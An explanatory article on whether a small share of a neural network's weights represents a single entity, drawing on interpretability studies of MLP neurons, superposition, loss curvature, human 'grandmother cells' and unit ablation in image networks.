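# Entity-specific weights in neural networks: how small a share of the parameters represents one concept

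## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Entity-specific weights are the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it represents a particular person, place, object or fact. The claim is that they make up a small fraction of a large network's weights, and that the rest have little influence on how the network represents that entity. For example, if the claim holds for a language model with several billion weights that completes "Barack Obama was born in" with "Hawaii", a researcher could in principle draw up a short list of the weights on which the model's answers about Obama depend.

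Two practical methods, model editing and unlearning, rely on some version of this claim. Model editing changes a trained model's weights so that it states a chosen fact differently, while unlearning changes them to remove chosen knowledge and keep the rest. Both would take little work and be fairly safe if the relevant weights were few and served nothing else, but they become harder the more widely knowledge is spread across the network's weights.

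### Weights, neurons and activations

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes them as the strengths of the connections between artificial neurons. A language model starts with random weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that after each attempt to predict the next word of a text, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. Nobody assigns weights to Obama, so if some are specific to him, they became so during training, and researchers have to find them afterwards.

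Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output, change with every prompt.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. A stack of blocks, usually called layers, updates these vectors one block after another. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately through a large set of neurons.

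Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, define a neuron of an MLP layer as a pair of vectors. One vector, the input weights, responds to a pattern in the incoming numbers. The other, the output weights, is what the neuron adds to the result. Write $x$ for the incoming vector, $k_j$ for the input weights of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ for its output weights. The neuron's activation is

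$$a_j = f(k_j \cdot x),$$

where $f$ is a simple function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer's output is the sum $a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots$ over all its neurons. Some researchers read this sum as a key-value memory, with $k_j$ as the key and $v_j$ as the stored value.

Because $a_j$ multiplies $v_j$, setting a neuron's activation to zero on every prompt has the same effect as setting its output weights to zero. Experiments that switch neurons off while a model runs therefore also provide evidence about its weights, even though they leave the stored weights unchanged.

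Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 7.61 billion weights. It has the same dimensions as its predecessor. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists these as 28 layers, vectors of 3,584 numbers and 18,944 neurons per MLP layer, which makes 530,432 neurons in total. The MLP layers in this family include a gate, a second set of input weights for each neuron, so one neuron has three vectors. These contain 10,752 weights, about 0.00014% of the model. All the MLP neurons together account for about 5.7 billion weights, three quarters of the total.

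### Three meanings of "a small fraction"

A small fraction can mean few neurons or few individual weights, wherever they lie. It can also describe a change to the network that stays inside one module (a single layer or matrix) or that has low rank, so a few vectors are enough to write it down. Researchers use all three senses, and even in a tiny layer, something can be small in one sense but not in another.

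An MLP layer with 4 inputs, 8 neurons and 4 outputs has 64 weights, ignoring the gate and any biases: 32 in the input matrix and 32 in the output matrix. Each neuron has four input weights and four output weights, or 12.5% of the total. Someone who says that one neuron represents Obama is picking out all eight of its weights, whether or not all eight matter.

A weight mask can select individual weights rather than whole neurons. It is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, that says which weights to keep, remove or change. Suppose a layer has eight neurons with eight weights each, and a mask selects five weights. They make up 7.8% of the layer's weights, fewer than a single neuron has, but they may lie in five different neurons, which is 62.5% of the neurons. The finding then looks highly localised only when measured by the share of weights.

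A rank-one update adds the product of a column vector and a row vector to a matrix. For the output matrix of the toy layer, the column has 4 numbers and the row has 8, so 12 numbers specify the update. Only 11 of them are free, since doubling the column and halving the row gives the same product. Each entry of the product is one number from the column times one from the row, so if none of the 12 is zero, all 32 entries of the output matrix change.

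| Choice in the 64-weight layer | Numbers that specify it | Weights it can alter | Neurons it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 8 | 8 (12.5%) | 1 of 8 |
| Five scattered weights | 5, plus their positions | 5 (7.8%) | up to 5 of 8 |
| Rank-one update to the output matrix | 12 | 32 (50%) | 8 of 8 |

The gap between the number of weights an edit changes and the number of values needed to specify it grows with the size of the matrix. One output matrix in Qwen2.5-7B has about 67.9 million entries, 0.9% of the model, but a rank-one change to all of them takes only 22,528 numbers to specify. An author can therefore describe the same edit as 0.9% of the weights or as 0.0003%, depending on whether they count the entries changed or the numbers that specify the change.

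An update that alters every entry can still affect one entity and spare another. Call the column $u$, the row $w$, the output matrix $W$ and the list of eight activations $a$. After the update the layer's output is

$$Wa + u\,(w \cdot a),$$

so the output moves only as far as $w \cdot a$ differs from zero. Let $w$ be (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1). Suppose that a prompt about Obama produces the activations (2, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Then $w \cdot a$ is 5, and the output shifts by five times $u$. Suppose that a prompt about Paris produces (1, 1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0). Then $w \cdot a$ is 1 − 1 + 2 − 2 = 0, and the output for Paris is exactly what it was, although every weight in the matrix is different. An edit of this kind demonstrates that a compact change can target one entity. Whether the network had stored that entity in few weights to begin with is a further matter, and the edit leaves it open.

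### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Localisation is any procedure that picks out the parts of a network thought to produce a behaviour. For instance, a procedure might rank neurons by how strongly they activate on prompts about Obama. This gives only a correlation, so researchers have to alter the chosen part to find out whether it helps cause the behaviour.

A part is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. The usual test is ablation, which means switching the part off or altering it, then asking the network about Obama again. The result can depend on how the part is altered. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish setting activations to zero, setting them to their average over a dataset, and overwriting them with activations from a different prompt. They prefer the last method because zero has no special meaning for an activation,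 and crude replacements can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use. Some of the damage may then come from the unusual state rather than from losing the representation of Obama.

Two different experiments test sufficiency. In the first, the researcher removes everything except the chosen part and checks whether the behaviour survives. In the second, the researcher activates the chosen part on a prompt that doesn't mention the entity. If the entity is Obama, the prompt could be "The spouse of X is", and the test is whether the model produces "Michelle". The second experiment is much easier to pass because the rest of the network is still running and can respond to the signal. Success shows that the part can select Obama, but the facts about him may be stored elsewhere.

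Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with two logic gates. In an AND gate, a behaviour needs both component A and component B. Removing either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. In an OR gate, either component is sufficient on its own, so removing just one changes nothing and neither is necessary. The OR case causes problems in practice because networks contain backup components that become active when others fail. This compensation tends to be partial (Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement of about 70%), so ablating the original component usually still has a visible effect, but the effect understates the component's normal importance.

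Specificity is the requirement that changing the chosen part leaves the model's handling of other entities and its general ability intact. This is needed because a prompt about Obama is also English text, states a fact, has a person as its subject and calls for a place name, and ablating a part that handles any of these will spoil the answer. In the toy layer, neuron 1 is active for both Obama and Paris, so switching it off disturbs both. It may well be necessary for Obama, but it is not specific to him. Neuron 3 is active for Obama but not for Paris, which makes it the better candidate, though it still needs to be tested on closely related entities such as Michelle Obama or George W. Bush. These are the hardest cases, so checking only distant entities is a weak test of specificity.

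*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) lists generality among the standards for a good edit, meaning that the change holds across rephrasings and contexts. For entity-specific weights, the effect must also hold across different facts about the entity. If an ablation removes the model's knowledge of Obama's birthplace in every phrasing but leaves its knowledge of his wife, his party and his vice-president intact, the result is evidence about one fact rather than about Obama as an entity.

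### A random set of the same size

Removing any part of a network tends to do some harm. A search through many candidates will also find some that look good by luck, since even the 64-weight layer has 7,624,512 different sets of five weights. Every study of this kind therefore needs a control in which the researcher applies the same treatment to a random set of the same size. Suppose that ablating 1,000 chosen neurons cuts a model's accuracy on questions about Obama from 90% to 20%. The localisation procedure has found something if ablating 1,000 random neurons cuts accuracy only to 85%, but very little if it cuts accuracy to 25%.

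Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turn this comparison into a formal test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They designed it for circuits, which are subnetworks of connected components, but the same logic applies to sets of weights. The researcher draws many random circuits, measures each one, and counts how often the chosen circuit beats them. The chosen circuit must beat at least 96 of 100 random draws to show, at the conventional 5% significance level, that it beats at least 90% of all random circuits.

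How much it means to beat a random set depends on the pool that set is drawn from. In the toy layer, six of the eight neurons are inactive on the Obama prompt, so removing a random neuron changes nothing three times out of four. Any active neuron beats that control, even one that is active for everybody. Drawing the random set from the same layers, and from units with similar activity, makes the comparison fairer. A stricter control is the set that the same procedure picked for a different entity, which Yona and colleagues call a "wrong cell". The test should also use new prompts, because a procedure can fit the quirks of the prompts it was run on.

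### Whether the rest has little influence

Even if a set of weights passes all of these tests, the second half of the claim, that the remaining weights have little influence on the entity, is not settled. Whether it is true depends on what "little influence" means. Individually, the remaining weights almost certainly matter little, but so do most weights in the chosen set, since changing one of 7.61 billion weights rarely alters an answer. The model does need the remaining weights as a group, because it cannot process an English sentence without them. The version worth testing is that the remaining weights hold no information specific to Obama and support answers about him only in the way they support answers about anyone.

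Two experiments can test that reading. One removes the chosen set and examines what the remainder can still do. Shi and colleagues propose a demanding version, in which the remainder's scores across prompts should be statistically independent of the full model's. If the remainder still scores "Hawaii" higher for Obama than for an invented name, the network stores some of the information elsewhere. This is plausible, since Quanta Magazine describes networks with many independent clusters of components that do the same thing, and notes that researchers can sometimes alter a model's knowledge of a concept by changing a part other than the one where strong evidence had located it. The other experiment leaves the chosen set intact and disturbs equally large or larger sets elsewhere, then compares the damage to answers about Obama with the damage to answers about other people.

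Influence also depends on the entity. In the toy layer, neurons 2, 5 and 6 are inactive for Obama, so deleting them would not affect how the layer represents him. The same three neurons supply five sixths of the total activation for Paris. In a table with a row for every weight and a column for every entity, each cell would record how much that weight matters to that entity. If the claim is true, almost every cell in each column is close to zero. A row can still contain many large values, because a weight with no bearing on Obama may matter to thousands of other entities. The sets of weights for different entities can also overlap, since several features can share a neuron (an arrangement known as superposition), as Obama and Paris share neuron 1. If each of 200 entities depended on 1% of a model's weights, the shares would add up to 200%, so some of the sets would have to overlap.

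## Why one entity might need few weights, and why it might not

A language model with 7 billion weights has far more storage than it needs for any one person or place. This is the simplest reason to expect an entity to take up only a small part of the model. But the same amount of information can be stored in a few weights or spread across all of them, so the share an entity uses depends on how networks store facts as well as on how much they can hold.

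### How much room one entity takes

Storage is measured in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so a fact with 256 equally likely answers takes 8 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits a weight can hold by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer were chosen at random, so a model that answers correctly must have stored them. Based on the number of possible values for each attribute, one person takes about 48 bits, excluding the name.

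Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored at most about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At the higher rate, a 7-billion-weight model could store about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random token sequences instead of biographies and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Their models were tiny, with about 80,000 to 6.9 million weights. Storing each weight in 32 bits rather than 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. Capacity per weight therefore varies with the model and the task, though in all three sets of experiments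 total capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

Suppose that a model stores 25 facts about Barack Obama at 8 bits each, or 200 bits in total. That is equivalent to the capacity of 100 weights at 2 bits per weight, 56 at 3.6 or 250 at 0.8. A hundred weights are 0.0000014% of a 7-billion-weight model. Ordinary training is less efficient than these experiments, but the number would still be small. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times in training fell by a factor of 20, to roughly 0.05 bits per weight. At that rate, the 200 bits would take the capacity of 4,000 weights. One MLP neuron of Qwen2.5-7B has 10,752 weights, enough to store about 100 such sets of facts at 2 bits per weight.

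None of this shows how many weights carry the information. A network that has to store two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in two weights can set the first weight to $a$ and the second to $b$, or it can set the first to $a+b$ and the second to $a-b$. Each number accounts for half of the storage in both cases, but in the second case reading $a$ requires both weights, and erasing $a$ changes both. The same kind of mixing works for 7 billion numbers in 7 billion weights.

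Capacity sets a minimum number of weights, since 200 bits can't fit into fewer than 13 weights of 16 bits each, but it sets no maximum. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding every weight to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, and they infer that models store knowledge very compactly across all layers. Compact storage is compatible with representing an entity in few weights or in many.

### A memory in which every fact touches every weight

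The linear associative memory is a simple model of storage in which mixing happens by design. It is a single matrix $W$ that stores pairs of vectors. Each pair has a key $k_i$, which stands for the thing asked about, and a value $v_i$, which stands for the answer. (The index $i$ counts facts here, whereas in the MLP formula $j$ counted neurons.) The matrix is the sum of one rank-one piece per fact:

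$$W = v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top + \dots + v_Nk_N^\top .$$

To recall fact $j$, the network multiplies $W$ by its key. If every key has length 1, the result is

$$Wk_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_j).$$

The first term is the right answer. The rest is interference from the other facts, each of which adds its own value, scaled by how much its key overlaps with $k_j$. If the keys are at right angles to each other, the overlaps are zero and recall is perfect.

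A memory with two facts is enough to see what happens when one is removed. Let the keys be $k_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $k_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$, which are at right angles, and let the values be $v_1 = (1, 2)$ and $v_2 = (3, 1)$. Subtracting $v_1k_1^\top$ deletes the first fact:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1.8 & 2.6 \\ 0.4 & 2.2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} -2.4 & 1.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

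All four weights have changed. The new matrix turns $k_1$ into (0, 0), so the first fact is gone, but it still turns $k_2$ into exactly (3, 1).

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space hardly overlap. In 3,584 dimensions, the vector size of Qwen2.5-7B, the typical overlap is about $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 1.7%. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a $d \times d$ matrix can store about $d^2$ facts, apart from logarithmic factors, when the keys and values are random. It can store only $d$ facts when each key uses a separate coordinate.

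A rough calculation explains the difference. Suppose the network compares its output with every possible answer and picks the best match. The right answer scores about 1. Each of the other $N$ facts adds an error of about $1/d$ to that score, because the error is the product of two small overlaps. The errors have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a total of about $\sqrt{N}/d$. With 100,000 facts in 3,584 dimensions, this is about 0.09, well below the right answer's score. The total error becomes as large as that score only when $N$ approaches $d^2$, which is about 12.8 million. The proof assumes that no two keys share an answer. Without that condition, a linear memory may hold as few as $d$ facts, but Nichani and colleagues show that an MLP can avoid this limit.

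In the memory with 100,000 facts, deleting the one about Obama changes each of the 12.8 million weights by about 0.3% of its typical size. After that, the answer for Obama is indistinguishable from noise, while the output for another entity with a random key changes by only 1.7% of the length of the deleted value. Storage can therefore be specific to an entity without being sparse. No small set of weights in such a matrix represents Obama, because each weight is a sum of 100,000 contributions and only one of them concerns him. Methods that edit a fact with a rank-one update rely on this view of storage.

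The specificity comes from the keys, which aren't random in a trained network and can overlap. If Michelle Obama's key overlaps with Barack Obama's by 0.5, deleting the fact stored under his key also subtracts half of that fact's value from her output.

### When only a few neurons are active

Adding or deleting a fact changes fewer weights if most entries of its key are zero. The key for an MLP layer's output matrix lists the layer's activations, one per neuron. In the product $v_ik_i^\top$, each neuron has its own column, and an inactive neuron's column contains only zeros. If $s$ neurons are active for Obama, adding or deleting a fact about him changes only the output weights of those $s$ neurons.

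An MLP layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 neurons with 3,584 output weights each. If 20 of them were active for Obama, a fact about him would involve 71,680 weights, or 0.1% of the output matrix and 0.0009% of the model. Interference would also fall, since two keys with no active neurons in common don't overlap. Two random sets of 20 neurons would have a neuron in common only about 2% of the time.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) examined, among other questions, whether real MLP layers work like this. The researchers studied a 247-million-weight language model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, and treated each neuron as one key-value memory cell. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at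 least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the top layer responded to text about television shows, while one in layer 5 responded mainly to text ending in the word "press". So the keys were recognisable, but most neurons responded to several patterns, and the published examples are phrases and topics rather than individual people or places.

The activations were also far from sparse enough for the 20-neuron picture. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. Two random sets, each containing a quarter of the layer's neurons, would have about 256 in common. In at least 68% of cases, the word that a layer's combined output ranked highest was not the top-ranked word for any of its neurons. When a neuron's top-ranked word matched the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases. Geva and colleagues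 suggest that single neurons may store very frequent patterns, while most other predictions are built from many neurons at once.

Not every active neuron helps represent the entity, however. Many of the hundreds that are active for a sentence about Obama may respond to its grammar or topic. The number of active neurons is therefore an upper limit on how many in a layer are involved in representing him. This is consistent with Yona and colleagues' finding that one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B can often control access to an entity.

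Designers can also build sparsity into a network. A mixture-of-experts model divides its MLP layers into many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such models with 32 experts, which used 8.8% of their weights on any one token, and found that storage capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. A model can therefore store nearly as much even if it doesn't use most of its weights on any one token. An ordinary model has no such built-in division, and training may or may not produce one.

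Some researchers doubt that MLP neurons should be described as "memory". In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) took a method for locating facts and used it to look for grammar in the language model BERT. The method identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". They conclude that MLP weights store patterns of word use, which need not correspond to facts or entities. If they are right, a small set of neurons may control the words a model produces about Obama in certain sentences but not store the model's information about him.

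### Facts in attention and facts in MLP layers

The arguments so far concern single matrices, but a transformer can store a fact in its attention layers or its MLP layers. Nichani and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer that receives a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", among irrelevant tokens, and must output the answer. They prove that it can reach 100% accuracy if either the number of attention weights or the number of MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Their constructions for the two cases store an entity in different places.

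In the MLP construction, attention picks out the subject and the relation and adds their vectors together to form a key. Two keys overlap by one half if they share a subject, like "Obama, birthplace" and "Obama, spouse", or a relation, like "Obama, birthplace" and "Merkel, birthplace". The layer's nonlinear function then raises these overlaps to a higher power, which shrinks them. The fifth power, for example, reduces one half to about 3%. Each fact therefore has a nearly independent entry, and two facts about Obama are no more closely linked than the birthplaces of two different people. A search for Obama's weights in such a network would find a separate entry for each fact about him.

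The attention construction keeps an entity's facts together. Attention layers consist of several parallel units called heads, and here each head handles a different group of subjects and relations. One head turns "Obama" into the sum of every answer connected with him, including Hawaii and Michelle. Another head turns "birthplace" into the sum of all birthplaces. Only Hawaii appears in both sums, so it gets the highest score. Everything about Obama as a subject passes through one head, but that head's weights also serve the other entities in its group.

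Nichani and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task. The number of facts the models could store grew in proportion to their total weights, and extra attention weights could make up for having fewer MLP weights. The experiments don't show which of the two constructions, if either, the trained models had learned. Allen-Zhu and Li likewise found that models with no MLP layers stored close to 2 bits per weight. A study that searches only the MLP layers could therefore miss part of what a model stores about an entity and report too small a fraction.

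### How superposition makes entities share neurons

A model with a separate neuron for every entity would soon run out of neurons. Qwen2.5-7B has 530,432 MLP neurons, and these are also needed for grammar, topics and much else. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes the general point that if a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, and being about Obama can be one.

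Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sharing dimensions causes interference, since one active feature looks like a weak version of its neighbours. This does less harm when features are rare, because two of them seldom occur together and the network's nonlinear function can filter out small errors. A named entity such as Obama is rare in this sense, because most sentences don't mention it.

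Entities could share neurons and still each have a small and fairly specific set of weights. Suppose, for illustration, that Qwen2.5-7B represented a million entities with 20 randomly chosen MLP neurons each. The average neuron would then serve about 38 entities. Switching off Obama's 20 neurons would remove his whole set. It would also affect some 730 other entities, but nearly all of them would lose just one neuron out of 20. A test on a handful of other people would probably find no damage. Such a small, specific set is less likely if similar entities share more neurons than chance would predict, or if each entity uses thousands.

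Elhage and colleagues say that it is very unclear how much of their toy results carries over to real networks. A shared neuron also doesn't prove that a network has too few neurons. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons came to serve several features even though there were enough for each feature to have its own. It also cites Adler and Shavit's proof about networks that compute with features rather than merely represent them. For a broad class of tasks, such a network with $m$ outputs needs at least about $m \log m$ weights, but the minimum number of neurons is only about $\sqrt{m \log m}$. Superposition may thus greatly reduce the number of neurons needed, but it can't reduce the number of weights below the number of things the network has to compute.

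### Directions that are flat on average

Another argument that an entity might need only a small fraction of the weights is based on how sensitive a network is to weight changes. Changing many weights at once moves the network in some direction in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. Some directions change the network's output a lot, while others hardly affect it.

The Fisher information matrix records this sensitivity. For a network with one output, let $g$ be the list of how fast that output changes as each weight changes, for a given input. The matrix $F$ is the average of $gg^\top$ over all inputs. If $\delta$ is a small change to the weights, the average squared change in the output is

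$$\delta^\top F\,\delta .$$

Each eigenvector of $F$ is a direction in which the weights can change, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly a small change in that direction affects the output. For a network that fits its training data well, $F$ also gives the curvature of the loss, the error that training minimises. A direction with an eigenvalue near zero is flat, meaning the weights can change along it without raising the error much.

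Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how these eigenvalues change as a network's layers get wider. With $M$ neurons per layer, the average eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, while the largest grows in proportion to $M$. The number of eigenvalues above any fixed size grows no faster than $M$, but the number of weights grows as $M^2$. So in a wide network, almost every direction is flat and a few are extremely steep. The proof covers networks with random weights, although Karakida and colleagues note that experimenters had for decades seen eigenvalues bunched around zero. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) extends the analysis to the cross-entropy loss, which language models also use.

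A direction that looks flat in $F$ can still matter for Obama, because $F$ is an average over inputs. Suppose one of 1,000 prompts is about Obama. Moving along direction A changes the output by 1 on every prompt, so its average squared change is 1. Moving along direction B changes the output by 10 on the Obama prompt and not at all on the others, so its average squared change is 100 divided by 1,000, or 0.1. B's average is a tenth of A's, even though B affects the answer about Obama far more. Information about a single entity should therefore lie mostly in directions that look flat on average.

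In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea by removing such directions from OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. They split MLP matrices into rank-one components and estimated the average curvature of each. In two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, they kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

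The curvature edit removed most of the model's verbatim recall. Given the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage, the original model reproduced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases, and the edited model did so in 3.4%. On famous quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to tune the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. For comparison, they trained a weight mask to suppress a chosen set of memorised passages. With the mask, the model still reproduced 6.0% of other passages from the same source and 60% of the quotations. Both methods somewhat reduced general language ability. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.0 to 22.8 with the edit and to 23.6 with the mask.

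The same approach worked on an image classifier that had learned random wrong labels for 10% of its training pictures. Afterward, it reproduced 3.5% of these labels, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5% of these pictures, up from 10.5%.

Merullo and colleagues then gave the edited language model other tasks, with these results:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
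| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The second and third rows matter most for entities. The model could still use facts it was given, so its losses on factual questions came largely from failing to retrieve facts from its weights. Its accuracy fell more on rarer kinds of fact. It fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies but barely changed on the largest cities of countries. (The frequency ranking is approximate, because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.) The larger losses on rarer facts fit the averaging argument, since a direction used for only a few rarely mentioned entities contributes little to average curvature.

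This evidence for entity-specific weights is limited, however, because the edit removed directions used by many facts at once and so can't show how many directions any one entity needs. The model kept at least three quarters of its performance on factual questions, so much of the knowledge lies in other layers or in the directions that were not removed. Merullo and colleagues think memorised material is probably highly distributed, and that some of the low-curvature directions may belong to precise, sophisticated mechanisms rather than to stored items. Each component they removed is also a rank-one matrix, so a fact could depend on a single direction and still involve tens of millions of weights.

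## Units for objects and people in image networks

The idea that one cell might represent one person is older than the networks in which it could be tested. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the neuroscientists Konorski and Lettvin proposed versions of it at almost the same time in the 1960s. Lettvin imagined a cell that responds to the sight of a familiar person, such as one's grandmother, and neuroscientists have called such a cell a "grandmother cell" ever since.

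### Brain cells that respond to one person

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded neurons in eight epilepsy patients. Doctors had placed electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to find where their seizures began. The patients looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a neuron fire, and in a later session showed three to eight different views of the subject of each of those pictures.

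The electrodes recorded 993 units, some of them single neurons and others small groups of neurons whose signals could not be separated. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different views of the same subject more consistently than to any of 99 random groups of pictures. One neuron fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and hardly at all for the other 80 pictures. A neuron in another patient fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

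Even so, Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each person has a cell of their own. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or objects, and the patients saw only a tiny sample of what they could recognise. The number of responsive units also counts against the idea. If a patient could recognise 10,000 people and things, and every neuron responded to exactly one of them, 94 pictures would contain the right one for about 1% of neurons, or nine of the 993. The researchers found 51, so each neuron probably responds to many things. The Aniston neuron, for example, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

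The group stated its view in the title of a later paper, *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008). Discover (2009) reported the group's estimate that each image activates about 0.1% of the neurons in this region, or about a million cells, and that each cell responds to a few dozen images. A small fraction can therefore be a large number of cells, each of which also responds to other people and objects.

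These recordings show which cells respond to a person, but not what would happen without those cells. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally still perceive images normally.

### Matching units to objects in a scene classifier

Researchers can switch off any unit in an artificial network and test the network again. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* with VGG-16, an image network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and ski resorts. In this convolutional network, each unit is a filter, a small set of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. This produces a map of where the unit is active in the image.

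To find out what each unit responds to, the researchers marked the 1% of positions, across all test images, where that unit was most active. A separate model marked where each of 1,825 visual concepts appeared. The score for a unit and a concept is the area where the two sets of marks overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. If 100 positions are marked for a unit, 200 for trees, and 50 of these are marked for both, the score is 50/250, or 20%. The researchers named each unit after its best-scoring concept.

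The last convolutional layer has 512 units, which together matched 51 classes of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours at a minimum score of 4%. Unit 150 matched airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, including airfields and hangars. On a different set of photographs, a simple threshold on this unit's activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

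The names are approximate. Unit 150's score was only 9%, and the model that marked the concepts was fairly inaccurate on objects. The ablation experiments don't depend on the names, because Bau and colleagues chose which units to ablate based on their effect on accuracy.

### Removing the important units, or everything else

For each kind of scene, the researchers switched off one unit at a time and measured how much worse the network became at telling that scene from all others. They ranked the units on training images and tested the resulting sets on new ones. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. The researchers then removed the top 20, and in a separate test removed the other 492 and kept only those 20:

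| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The intact network scores 31.4 percentage points above chance on ski resorts. Removing the 20 units eliminates 89% of that margin, while keeping only those units preserves 88% of it. Labeling every picture a ski resort would score 50% on this test, so the 20 units must also help the network reject other scenes. Across all 365 scenes, removing each scene's top 20 units reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

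Twenty units are 3.9% of the layer. In the standard VGG-16 design, each unit has 4,608 input weights and feeds about 200,700 weights in the next layer, so the 20 units account for about 4.1 million weights, or 3% of the network's roughly 136 million. Switching off the other 492 units disables about 101 million weights, nearly three quarters of the network. Most of these weights are in one large matrix after the last convolutional layer.

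This is strong evidence that the rest of that layer has little influence on whether the network recognises a ski resort. The evidence doesn't extend to the whole network, because the 12 earlier convolutional layers stayed intact, and each of the 20 units takes input from all 512 units in the layer before it.

The 20 units also matter for other scenes. Removing them lowered accuracy over all scenes by 0.7 points, which adds up to about 255 points across 365 equally common scenes. Ski resorts could have lost at most 100 points, so the other scenes together lost at least 155. Some sharing is unavoidable because the layer has only 512 units, and listing 20 for each of the 365 scenes puts the average unit on 14 lists. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that most clearly matched a concept tended to be important for many scenes. The network thus represents a ski resort as a combination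 of widely used parts, such as snow and trees.

They ran similar tests on a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into realistic images, in this case of churches. In a layer of 512 units, removing the 20 that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% and left the buildings unchanged. Almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to produce trees. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky, so their effect depended on what the rest of the network was generating at that spot.

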